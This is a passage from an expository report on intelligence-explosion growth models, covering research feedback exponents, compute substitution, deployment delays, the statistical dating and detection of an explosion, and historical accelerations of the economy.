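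Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain has been roughly 9 per cent per point since the launch of coding agents. By this estimate, the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though they think it is getting stronger.

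### One curve from two research processes

The growth rate under full automation depends on λ − β, so we can infer the difference between the exponents from a graph of A, but not their ratio. The example below shows why this matters; its arithmetic is original, not taken from a published result.

Company P has GovAI's central values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Extra researchers help it a great deal, but ideas quickly get harder to find. Company Q has λ = 0.89 and β = 0.50, so extra researchers help it less, but the difficulty of finding ideas rises more slowly. The difference λ − β is 0.39 at both companies. If the constant c is also the same, their graphs of software quality are identical at every moment, even though r is 1.39 at P and 1.78 at Q.

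Now suppose both companies gradually move AI researchers from improving capabilities to checking that new systems are safe. The share of labour left on capabilities falls as A^(−γ), where a larger γ means a faster shift. Labour on capabilities then grows as A^(1−γ), and the growth rate changes as A^(λ(1−γ)−β). The growth rate keeps rising only if λ(1 − γ) > β, or equivalently γ < 1 − 1/r.

With γ = 0.35, the share on capabilities falls by about 22 per cent each time A doubles. Both companies in the table start at the pace in GovAI's calculation.

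| | Company P | Company Q |
|---|---|---|
| λ and β | 1.40 and 1.01 | 0.89 and 0.50 |
| r | 1.39 | 1.78 |
| Time for ten doublings of A, no diversion | 18 months | 18 months |
| Growth rate after ten doublings, no diversion | 15 times the initial rate | 15 times the initial rate |
| Value of γ at which acceleration stops | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Time for ten doublings, γ = 0.35 | 74 months | 40 months |
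| Growth rate after ten doublings, γ = 0.35 | 0.5 times the initial rate | 1.7 times the initial rate |

The same safety rule ends the acceleration at P and only slows it at Q. A regulator who had only the graphs could not know in advance which effect the rule would have.

Better data could separate the two. Before full automation, the size of the research staff does not depend on A, so its effect is visible. If the staff grows at a steady rate, software quality eventually grows r times as fast, because the growth rate A^(−β) × E^λ is constant only when β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E. With staff growing by 20 per cent a year, A would grow by about 28 per cent a year at P and 36 per cent at Q. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional way to infer whether the feedback will explode as checking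 whether algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs behind them. The historical ratio of these growth rates gives λ/β and the later curve gives λ − β, which determines both exponents.

Records of research inputs would also help after full automation. If each company doubled the number of AI researchers working on capabilities, for example by giving them more chips to run on, progress would become about 2.6 times as fast at P but only 1.9 times as fast at Q. Companies have information on their research inputs, and GovAI wants them to report some of it.

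These methods assume that λ and β do not change when AI takes over the research. They might change, because a million copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than a million people would. The ambiguity is still much less serious than the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, where even a complete record of behaviour does not determine an agent's goal. An outsider who can see staff numbers as well as results could estimate r without knowing anything about the AI's architecture.

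### The time between rounds of improvement

The equations above treat feedback as instantaneous, but it takes time to design, train, test and install each new system before it can help with the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University calls the length of one cycle of this feedback loop the "generation time" and shows that it largely determines what kind of explosion is possible.

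Ord separates two kinds of faster-than-exponential growth that economists' models tend to merge. In both, the doubling time keeps shrinking. In singular growth, a quantity A passes every finite level before some fixed date, while in the other kind it is finite on every date. When dA/dt is a power of A, as in GovAI's model, all growth faster than exponential is singular. This result depends on the choice of equation, because if dA/dt is A × log A, growth is faster than exponential but A never reaches infinity. Ord thinks this could happen if A measured the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of that number.

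When improvements arrive in separate rounds, this second kind of growth becomes the normal case. If A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If each round instead takes one unit of time and adds A² to A, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. They rise very fast, but A is still finite at any given date, because only finitely many rounds have happened by then and each produces a finite number.

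Ord proves that growth is singular only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on have no finite total, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies ability by a huge factor. If the rounds instead last 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on, they add up to two years, and a singularity follows even if each round adds the same amount of ability.

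A fixed deployment delay therefore removes the infinite point. Suppose a company always tests a system for three months before using it for research. The labour available over the next three months comes from systems that already exist, so it is finite and produces a finite improvement. The same is true of every later three-month period. The argument applies to GovAI's law whenever β is positive, however large r is.

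However, progress may be extremely fast even with the delay. In Chalmers's example of computers that design faster computers, speed became infinite after four years because each doubling took half as long as the last. If no doubling can take less than a month, speed never becomes infinite. But from just before the end of the fourth year, it doubles every month, a 4,096-fold increase each year.

Ord thinks a floor like this is likely. Some loops are very short, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it, but they improve only a small part of the research process and would soon run out of useful changes. Others, such as designing a successor to current chip-making machines, take decades. He suggests that an explosion might begin at the exponential pace of human research and accelerate while generation times fall. Once they could fall no further, growth would continue at a much faster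 exponential pace and then level off.

An observer in the accelerating phase could not tell from recent growth whether a singularity lay ahead. Capability might grow by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would keep accelerating but never become infinite. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future relationship between capability and its rate of increase, so no finite set of measurements can settle the question without strong assumptions about the equation. Ord still counts accelerating returns over a finite period as limited evidence for an explosion.

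He is also not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The practical questions are how short the rounds could become and how far A could rise before the equation stops fitting. GovAI notes that training runs can take three months or more, but that companies can also repeatedly improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

### Whether compute holds research back

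AIs that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might gain little from its millionth AI researcher. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace compute in AI research.

The crucial quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, companies respond by using about σ per cent more compute per employee. A high σ means that they can easily replace one with the other. Whitfill and Wu derive three conditions for a software-only explosion, in which the stock of chips stays the same:

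- If σ is above 1, labour can make up for scarce compute, and GovAI's condition that λ exceeds β applies.
- If σ is exactly 1, labour's contribution to research counts for only a fraction of λ, and that fraction of λ has to exceed β.
- If σ is below 1, compute sets a ceiling on useful research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires a negative β, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

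Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a human staff of constant size could then set off an explosion without help from AI. In the middle case, compute has the same effect on the exponent as diverting labour to safety work. Acceleration stops once compute's share of the research reaches 0.28 with Company P's exponents, or 0.44 with Company Q's.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. A simple model gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute appeared to be good substitutes.

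The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute, so it can become more expensive even as chips get cheaper. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, where extra labour is useless without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms do not remove this bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier models in the same proportion.

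The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions, and neither is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. They describe the results of all their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but one check that changed the price of compute lowered σ in the simple model from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below the threshold of 1, although the result is also consistent with a value slightly above it.

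The dispute is about how well small experiments predict results at large scale. If researchers could test ideas with a thousandth of the compute of a frontier model, they could run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that such a fixed advantage does not change the conditions for an explosion. The advantage would have to keep growing, for instance because each generation of AI was better than the last at extrapolating from small tests. GovAI considers such progress plausible but regards the evidence on compute as mixed.

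### Feedback through chips and money

A fixed stock of chips is a reasonable assumption for a few months. Over several years, AI could also improve the chips and earn the money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of research sectors with two kinds of feedback. Better technology in one sector speeds up research in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two together overcome diminishing returns.

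A simplified version with two sectors shows how weak feedback loops can combine. Suppose AI researchers work on both software and hardware, and their number is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by hardware quality. If their number grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows at that rate multiplied by the r for software, and hardware quality at that rate multiplied by the r for hardware. The workforce's growth rate is the sum of these two rates, so growth accelerates if the two values of r add up to more than 1. With r = 0.8 for software and 0.3 for hardware, neither sector could explode alone, but together they could because the values add up to 1.1.

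In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of tasks in other sectors. With parameters based on recent trends in AI progress, the model reaches a singularity within six years. They also find that hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent this result if automation advances quickly enough.

The six-year figure is not a forecast of when AI will take off, because it assumes that software research is already fully automated and depends on the strength of loops that nobody has measured well. Ord's objection about generation times also applies more strongly here than to a software-only model, because somebody has to build factories and power stations before better chip designs become more compute. However, the network weakens one common argument against an explosion. Even if r is below 1 for software alone, or compute is a bottleneck with today's chips,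 progress would not necessarily fade over a period long enough to build more hardware.

### What a single quantity hides

All these models summarise progress with a few quantities, of which A is usually the most important. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that A could explode without producing an AI that is good at much else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In Reed's view, AI systems get good at what they can practise. AI systems doing AI research in a data centre can practise programming and run experiments on models, but they have no comparable way to practise running a company or negotiating with an armed group. They might score better and better on tests of such skills while hardly improving at the skills themselves.

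Reed gives an example from programming, where practice is easiest. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. He expects the gap to be wider in fields where success depends on how customers, voters or opponents react, because that information does not exist until somebody deploys the system.

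Reed's essay is openly speculative, and he calls the claim about companies' data partly a guess. One reply is that automated researchers might discover how to make AI learn new tasks quickly, so that it could pick up the missing skills on the job. Reed doubts that they could develop such a method without varied real problems to test it on. Even if he is right, AI research itself could still accelerate, because quick and reliable feedback is easiest to get in that field.

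Cunningham and colleagues include the same distinction in their models. "Narrow" capabilities help find better algorithms, while "broad" capabilities are useful in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones rise slowly, and a graph of algorithmic efficiency would look the same as if both had accelerated.

Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening, as Hutter's rescaled chess score did. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. He thinks time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, have a similar weakness.

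### Which conclusions depend on r

In all of these models, fully automating AI research produces sustained acceleration only if the gains outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. A fixed minimum delay prevents a mathematical singularity. Neither result depends on the exact value of any parameter.

Whether acceleration continues once AI does all the research is much less certain. If labour can replace compute, it depends on whether r is above 1, and the credible intervals include values on both sides of 1. If labour cannot replace compute, even an r well above 1 makes no difference until the supply of chips grows. Agreement about r would therefore not settle the question while estimates of σ range from about zero to 2.58.

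But an intelligence explosion, in the sense of years of progress within months, does not require r above 1. GovAI's calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any sudden speed-up when millions of AI researchers join a few thousand human ones. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.56, so that r is about 0.9, and automation increases research labour a thousandfold. Progress immediately becomes about 32 times as fast, because 1000^0.5 ≈ 32, and then slows gradually. Ten doublings of software quality, which would take nearly four years at the current pace, take less than two months.

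That calculation ignores compute and the time each round of improvement takes, and either could prevent the jump. If useful experiments need frontier-sized amounts of compute, a thousand times more researchers would have little to work with. If each doubling needs a new three-month training run, ten doublings take at least two and a half years. Evidence that r is below 1 would be a reason to expect a burst of progress to slow down, but how large the burst could be depends mainly on compute and the length of each round.

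## Statistical limits on dating and recognising an explosion

GovAI's growth law gives one date for each set of parameters. It treats every discovery as arriving on schedule, and with its central values the doubling times add up to 19 months. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a preprint from October 2026, Li, Gao and colleagues kept the same feedback but let the discoveries arrive at random. They asked how widely the date would vary and how soon an observer could tell that an explosion had begun. They offer their figures as illustrations rather than forecasts.

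### Improvements that arrive at random

In the model, each improvement multiplies software quality by the same factor, such as 1.01 or 2. The wait for the next improvement is random, but it gets shorter on average as quality rises. If each improvement is a doubling, the average waits are the doubling times from GovAI's calculation, starting at 4.5 months. The explosion is the moment when infinitely many improvements have happened. The time until then is the sum of all the waits, so it is random too.

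Li and colleagues give each wait an exponential distribution, which physicists also use for the time until an atom decays. A wait that averages 4.5 months has about a 5 per cent chance of lasting more than 13.5 months, and about the same chance of ending within a week. Later waits are too short to affect the date much. With doublings, the first wait accounts for 42 per cent of the variance in the date and the first three for 80 per cent, so an explosion that comes late has usually had a slow start.

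If each improvement adds only 1 per cent, software needs about 70 of them to double, so the long and short waits between them largely cancel out. Every row in the table starts at a pace of one doubling every 4.5 months.

| Gain from each improvement | Average date of explosion | 5–95% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
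| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14.0% |
| Tenfold increase | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 19.6% |

Larger improvements make both very early and very late dates more likely. How one matches the starting pace across the rows affects the chance of an explosion within a year, but not the spread of dates relative to their average.

In this model, randomness affects when an explosion happens but not whether it does. An explosion is certain if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, and impossible otherwise. This holds even if the improvements vary randomly in size, although the date is then harder to predict. When each improvement is a doubling, the standard deviation of the wait is 37 per cent of its average. For one mixture of many small improvements and a few enormous ones, chosen to have the same average wait, it is 49 per cent.

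Most of the mathematics behind the timing law was already known, some of it from work on congestion in computer networks. The law's weak point is the size of an improvement, which Li and colleagues call a free parameter with no direct empirical counterpart. The right size depends on how progress happens, not on how coarsely forecasters choose to describe it. If a doubling consists of 70 small, independent advances, its duration varies much less than an exponential wait would, and the first row of the table applies even if we call the doubling a single improvement. The third row applies only if progress depends on rare breakthroughs that each double software quality.

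Nobody expects software quality to become infinite, and a fixed deployment delay removes the infinite point here too. Li and colleagues calculate that with a three-month delay and GovAI's exponents, the number of doublings achieved so far would itself eventually double about every 6.4 months. However, most of the uncertainty about the explosion's date arises long before the infinite point. Without a delay, the pace of progress has risen more than tenfold after the ninth doubling. The date of that doubling has a standard deviation of 6.9 months, compared with 7.0 months for the explosion itself. Even if physical limits stopped growth later, the date of a tenfold speed-up would therefore be almost as uncertain as the calculated date of the explosion.

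### Forecasting from inside the explosion

As the explosion approaches, the forecast's error shrinks in calendar time but not as a fraction of the time remaining, even if the forecaster knows every parameter.

Suppose again that each improvement is a doubling. At the start, when the average wait for the next improvement is 4.5 months, the explosion is on average 19 months away, with a 5–95 per cent range of 9.7 to 31.9 months. Once the average wait has fallen to one month, the rest of the process matches the original, except that every average wait is shorter by the same factor. The explosion is then about 4.2 months away on average, with a range of 2.1 to 7.1 months. When the average wait reaches one week, these figures apply in weeks instead of months. The range has by then narrowed from 22 months to five weeks, but its upper end is still 3.3 times its lower end.

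The history of earlier improvements does not help predict the date of an explosion either. The waits between improvements are exponentially distributed, so a long quiet period does not mean that the next improvement is any closer. The forecast date moves back by a day for every day without an improvement, then jumps to an earlier date when one arrives.

This matters for any response that takes time to prepare. Li and colleagues calculate that a new safety regime that takes twelve months to set up must be started while the average doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time. Their model begins on the day AI takes over all AI research, which has not happened yet. The doubling time is already down to 4.5 months on that day, so a twelve-month response begun then would come too late in 14 per cent of cases. If improvements were 1 per cent each, it would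 almost never come too late.

Li and colleagues suggest tying plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date. This seems sensible because the doubling time adjusts as progress speeds up, while a date chosen in advance can only become outdated. They also say that their result concerns only uncertainty due to chance. A forecaster who did not know r at the start could learn about it along the way, which would reduce a different kind of uncertainty.

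### An infinite average and a median of 17 months

Uncertainty about the parameters has a stranger effect than chance, because the predicted wait grows without limit as the growth exponent ε = λ − β falls towards its critical value of zero. At zero, growth is exponential and never explodes. GovAI's central values give an ε of 0.39. Without randomness, the time to the explosion is 1/(εg), where g is the starting growth rate of 0.154 per month, so the wait is 16.7 months. If ε were a tenth as large, the wait would be about 14 years, and if it were a hundredth as large, about 139 years.

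Suppose a forecaster is sure that ε is positive but considers all small values about equally likely. Values between 0.001 and 0.01 are then ten times less likely than values between 0.01 and 0.1, but they lead to waits ten times longer, so the two bands contribute the same amount to the average wait. Each of the infinitely many tenfold bands below them also contributes that amount. The average wait is therefore infinite, even though the forecaster is certain that the explosion will happen.

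The median is not affected, because it depends only on the middle wait, not on the length of the longest ones. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution for r that matches one of the published 90 per cent intervals, 0.73 to 2.09. This distribution gives a 74 per cent probability that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7 per cent chance that it exceeds ten.

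Nearly all the risk of a very long wait comes from not knowing r, rather than from chance. If r is known to be 1.39 and each improvement is a doubling, the probability of waiting more than five years is only about 1 in 7,000.

The median of 17.3 months leaves out the cases where r is 1 or less and no explosion happens, which have a 26 per cent probability. With those cases included, the same assumptions give an even chance of an explosion only after about 27 months. Li and colleagues also point out that their arithmetic is not evidence for the interval itself, which comes from limited data on one subfield of AI research.

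Something would surely change the process within a few centuries, so the infinite average should not be taken literally. But cutting the calculation off at 100 years gives a different average from cutting it off at 1,000, and no data could show which cutoff is right. Forecasters should therefore give the median and the chance of a long wait instead of an expected date for an explosion.

### Telling acceleration from steady growth

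GovAI wants companies to report data that would help governments detect the onset of an explosion. Li and colleagues calculated how quickly an observer could detect it under very favourable conditions. The observer records how long each improvement takes to arrive, then decides between two hypotheses after a fixed number of improvements. The first is that improvements arrive at a constant average rate, so growth is exponential. The second is that each improvement raises the arrival rate by a known percentage. The observer must have at most a 5 per cent chance of error whichever hypothesis is true.

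At first the two hypotheses predict almost the same waits. If each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ, then after k improvements the hypotheses differ by kℓ. The evidence from one wait grows roughly with the square of that difference. Adding up the squares over n improvements gives a total proportional to ℓ²n³, and the observer needs a fixed amount of evidence, so n has to be proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). For an error rate of 5 per cent,

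n ≈ 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

when ℓ is small. Li and colleagues call this the cube-root law. With improvements of 1 per cent, ℓ is about 0.0039 and the formula gives 129, very close to the exact answer of 130.

If each improvement is an eighth as large, the observer needs about four times as many to recognise an explosion. Together they add up to only half as much acceleration, so an explosion made of small steps can be recognised at an earlier stage.

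| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time of decision | Pace at decision, compared with the start | Time left, 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 times | 9.4–10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 3 times | 4.4–6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 times | 0.85–2.8 months |
| Tenfold increase | 5 | 24.9 months | 89 times | 0.08–0.64 months |

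With improvements of 1 per cent, the observer can decide while most of the expected time is still ahead. With doublings, the observer can decide only after progress has become about eleven times as fast, and the explosion follows within one to three months. With tenfold increases, the observer may have less than three days left. Smaller improvements would therefore let an observer date an explosion better and recognise it earlier.

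A government that feared missing an explosion much more than raising a false alarm might accept a higher chance of error than the 5 per cent standard allows. By the same formula, accepting a 20 per cent chance of error would reduce the number of 1 per cent improvements needed from 130 to about 83. The decision would come two months earlier, after about 4.6 months, but there would be a one in five chance of declaring an explosion when growth is steady.

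### What a real observer would not know

The test assumes that the observer knows the starting rate. If the observer does not, Li and colleagues expect the number of improvements needed to rise by a factor of about 1.59, though they have not proved this. With improvements of 1 per cent, the decision would then come after about 9 months instead of 6.6.

Not knowing how strong the acceleration would be is a more serious problem. If it could be arbitrarily slight, no fixed number of observations is enough to distinguish it from steady growth, because a slight enough acceleration produces practically the same record. The observer would have to choose the weakest acceleration worth detecting and design the test for that. This is reasonable for policy, since an acceleration too weak to show up for decades is not an emergency.

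The test also allows only one decision and assumes that any acceleration begins with the first observation. A real monitor would check repeatedly for an acceleration that might begin at any time, and each check could raise a false alarm. Twenty independent checks, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm 64 per cent of the time. Successive checks share most of their data, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent. Li and colleagues leave the design of a continuous alarm as an open problem.

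Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the observer sees every improvement as it happens. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, and a day later three were removed because of a sign error. Li and colleagues use this example to show how hard it is to say when a new idea has arrived, since somebody still has to check it and put it to use. In AI research, it is also unclear what to measure. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure how far AI research has been automated, and that leading developers report different statistics, which may not be the most useful ones for forecasting. GovAI also acknowledges that nobody knows how a measure of software quality should weigh cheaper systems against more capable ones, and leaves a precise definition of an intelligence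 explosion to future work.

Quarterly totals contain no more information than the full record they summarise, so an observer who has only those totals would need at least as long as the table suggests. But this limit applies only to observers who rely on that record. An observer who also knew how many AI researchers a company was running, or how much of its computing power they used, might recognise an explosion sooner.

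### Looking for the feedback instead of the bend

Even if an observer could reliably tell that progress was accelerating, they would not know the cause. The test compares only two hypotheses, so if a company sped up its research by buying more chips every month, the observer could conclude that an explosion was under way. The date the model predicts could also be wrong. If the rounds of improvement eventually stopped getting shorter, as Ord expects in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an observer of the early rounds would be right that progress was accelerating but wrong to expect an infinite point.

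Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes measuring the feedback directly. He defines a reproduction number for AI research, which works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ is how much harder further progress has become. Suppose a gain could make later research 3 per cent more productive, half of that benefit survives, and progress has become 1 per cent harder. R is then 1.5, and the effect of the gain grows from one development cycle to the next. If only a quarter survives, R is 0.75 and the effect fades. The same AI model could therefore be above or below the threshold of 1, depending on how quickly a company checks and uses its work.

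In the basic version of this model, more chips or staff make progress faster without changing R, so the speed of progress alone doesn't show whether there is self-amplifying feedback. Just above the threshold, amplification is so weak that it looks like ordinary acceleration. Burtsev concludes that the slope of a benchmark graph is not enough to tell which side of the threshold research is on.

The delay before a gain produces a better research system also limits how fast the gain can be amplified. However much research a company does, the amplification rate cannot exceed ln R divided by that delay. If R is 1.2 and the delay is six months, the effect of a small gain would take at least 23 months to double. Feedback could therefore be above the threshold for a long time before anyone saw growth accelerate, and if someone could measure R, they could give early warning.

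Nobody has yet done so. Burtsev says that current evaluations measure parts of the loop but do not identify how a gain in AI's research ability affects the productivity of later AI development. The estimates would have to cover successive development cycles, and if each takes months, a year provides only a few data points. Cunningham and colleagues derived a closely related threshold, and their estimate that the feedback is still below it is the closest thing to a measurement so far. The estimate is rough, but it can be made before progress accelerates.

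Measuring one company at a time could also miss the threshold. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's, through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs. Neither could sustain the feedback alone, but the pair has a combined reproduction number of 1.1. A regulator would have to know how much the companies learn from each other, and couldn't fully determine that from either company's records.

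## The historical record and the absence of an observed explosion

More than sixty years after Good described the intelligence explosion, nobody has observed one. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that this absence should make people more sceptical of claims that superintelligence will soon cause a catastrophe.

### Sixty years without an instance

El Louadi, of the University of Tunis, was answering two works from 2025 that predicted disaster from superintelligent AI. He counts "exactly zero instances" of Good's mechanism in the record up to November 2025, and supports his scepticism with four observations:

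- Experiments in self-improvement brought modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off.
- People, not AI models, devised every major new architecture between 2023 and 2025.
- Performance rose smoothly with computing power, without a sudden upward bend.
- Progress became more expensive. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion in about five years, while the yearly gain on a test called MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

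The spending and test scores are weak evidence against an explosion. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with a maximum score of 100 per cent, so yearly gains must shrink as models approach it. Rising costs are also compatible with an explosion, because in GovAI's growth model a fast-growing AI workforce can make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

El Louadi's evidence for smooth progress has a different problem. He calculated the line he calls the observed trend instead of plotting measured results. He put the historical growth in training compute into a formula that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, in which a model's errors fall as a power of its training compute. The formula has no term for AI systems' contributions to research, so it would give the same line whether or not they contributed.

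El Louadi's evidence that self-improvement levels off comes partly from OpenAI's o1 and o3, models that reason at length before they answer. He reports that their gains stop after two to four additional reasoning steps. But this does not test Good's mechanism, because a model that reasons longer about one question has not changed itself or built a successor. El Louadi also quotes a sceptical verdict from a 2025 review by McKenzie and colleagues, but the review is missing from his reference list.

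Parts of his case are now out of date. He describes current models as narrow, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported an AI-generated argument about whether solutions to the equations of fluid flow can become infinite in finite time when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The argument has a version that a computer can check, and according to Li and colleagues, the Clay Mathematics Institute described the problem as apparently settled. AI research is also no longer done entirely by humans, since by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was running coding agents for 3.1 workdays per human workday.

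Neither development is an intelligence explosion. Li and colleagues point out that the figure for agents does not measure how much useful research they do, and that people still steer the work. In their view, recent events do not establish that a self-sustaining feedback loop exists. El Louadi's central observation therefore still holds, although he concedes that data up to 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration.

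### When absence counts as evidence

El Louadi says that sixty years without an observed explosion require a Bayesian update, but he does not calculate one. The size of the update depends on how probable each hypothesis made that absence.

Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that AI can set off an explosion and that it cannot. If the first hypothesis gave a 30 per cent chance of an explosion by now, it gave a 70 per cent chance of the outcome we have seen. The second hypothesis gave that outcome a 100 per cent chance. The probability that AI can set off an explosion is now

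(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.35 / 0.85 ≈ 41%

The table repeats the calculation for other hypotheses, always starting from 50 per cent.

| Chance of an explosion by now, under the hypothesis | Probability of the hypothesis after no explosion |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |

Suppose an intelligence explosion can't begin until AI has fully automated AI research. This hypothesis belongs in the top row. Nobody has fully automated AI research, so the hypothesis implies that no explosion could have happened yet, and the absence of one doesn't change the hypothesis's probability. Similarly, Fermi's theory implied that his uranium pile could not sustain a reaction when it was thirty layers high, so the lack of one at that height was not evidence against the theory.

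The number of years without an intelligence explosion is a poor measure of the evidence against one, because computers could contribute very little to AI research for most of the period since 1965. The lack of an explosion in that time counts much only against predictions that it would come early. The years that count most are those in which AI systems could do a large part of the research, and there have been few, if any, of them.

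Most people would probably divide their belief among several versions. Suppose someone gives 25 per cent to a version with a 30 per cent chance of an explosion by now, 25 per cent to the version that requires automated research, and 50 per cent to no explosion ever. After sixty years without an explosion, the total probability of one falls only from 50 to 46 per cent, but the automated-research version's share of that total rises from half to 59 per cent. The record has changed this person's view of what an explosion would require more than their view of whether one is possible.

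One objection to the version that requires automation is that its defenders may never have to give it up. However long we wait without seeing an explosion, they can say that automation is incomplete because somebody still sets the priorities or approves the budget.

To avoid this, they would have to say in advance what counts as automated research, how much acceleration they expect and how soon. Some of the growth models come close to doing so. With Li and colleagues' illustrative figures, there is a 74 per cent probability that r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, and in that case a 15 per cent chance that the explosion comes more than five years after full automation. Suppose, then, that five years of fully automated research passed without one. The probability that r is above 1 would fall from 74 to about 30 per cent:

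(0.74 × 0.15) / (0.74 × 0.15 + 0.26) ≈ 0.30

So five years without an explosion after full automation would be far stronger evidence against one than the previous sixty years. A weaker test is possible sooner. Cunningham and colleagues think each gain in AI capability is adding more to research productivity than the last. If this effect stopped growing while companies automated much more of their research, that would count against an explosion, though not decisively, because the tasks people still did could be limiting the overall pace of research (Amdahl's law).

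### Earlier accelerations of the economy

No intelligence explosion has happened yet, but the world economy has sped up before. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, counts at least two marked accelerations in the last 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hardly anyone foresaw either.

Robin Hanson treats these events as changes between modes of growth. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he wrote that the economy was doubling every 15 years and might move within about fifty years to a faster mode, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted two million years of world output with three modes (hunting, farming and industry). Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. If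 the next mode were also a hundred times faster, the economy would double in about 55 days. Hanson says the pattern only "weakly" suggests such a change within the next century.

That caution is justified, because three modes give only two transitions, and two similar ratios could easily be a coincidence. The figures for the distant past are also very uncertain. Hanson started from a series by the economist Brad De Long, who had joined output statistics to older population estimates. Hanson then revised the prehistoric part. His estimate of the growth rate in the hunting mode therefore depends heavily on guesses about how many people were alive.

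The number of accelerations also depends on what one measures. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, studied total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. He found that its yearly increments became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Hanson sees only one new growth mode begin in that period.

The earlier accelerations also differ from an intelligence explosion in two ways. They changed how people produced food and goods, while the human brain stayed much the same. They also appear in the record as faster growth of total output, whereas an explosion confined to software could transform AI research within months and have little effect on output at first. Even if a fourth growth mode arrived, we could not tell from Hanson's pattern whether AI had caused it. The pattern is better evidence that growth rates can change enormously than that an intelligence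 explosion is coming.

Roodman used a different model, in which growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger. His equation has the same form as GovAI's law for software, but it describes world output instead of software quality and includes a random element. From data going back to 10,000 BCE, he estimated that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. In the model's projections, output becomes infinite at a median date of 2047, and the probability that this never happens is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

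Infinite output is physically impossible, as Roodman recognises, so the tiny probability mainly measures how much the model leaves out. He suggests taking the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks. It might grow far faster, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroyed something it depends on. The best evidence against continuing acceleration is that output per person in the United States has grown steadily for the last two centuries, by about 1.7 per cent a year. Roodman replies that economic theory explains acceleration more easily than it explains this steadiness, which might be temporary.

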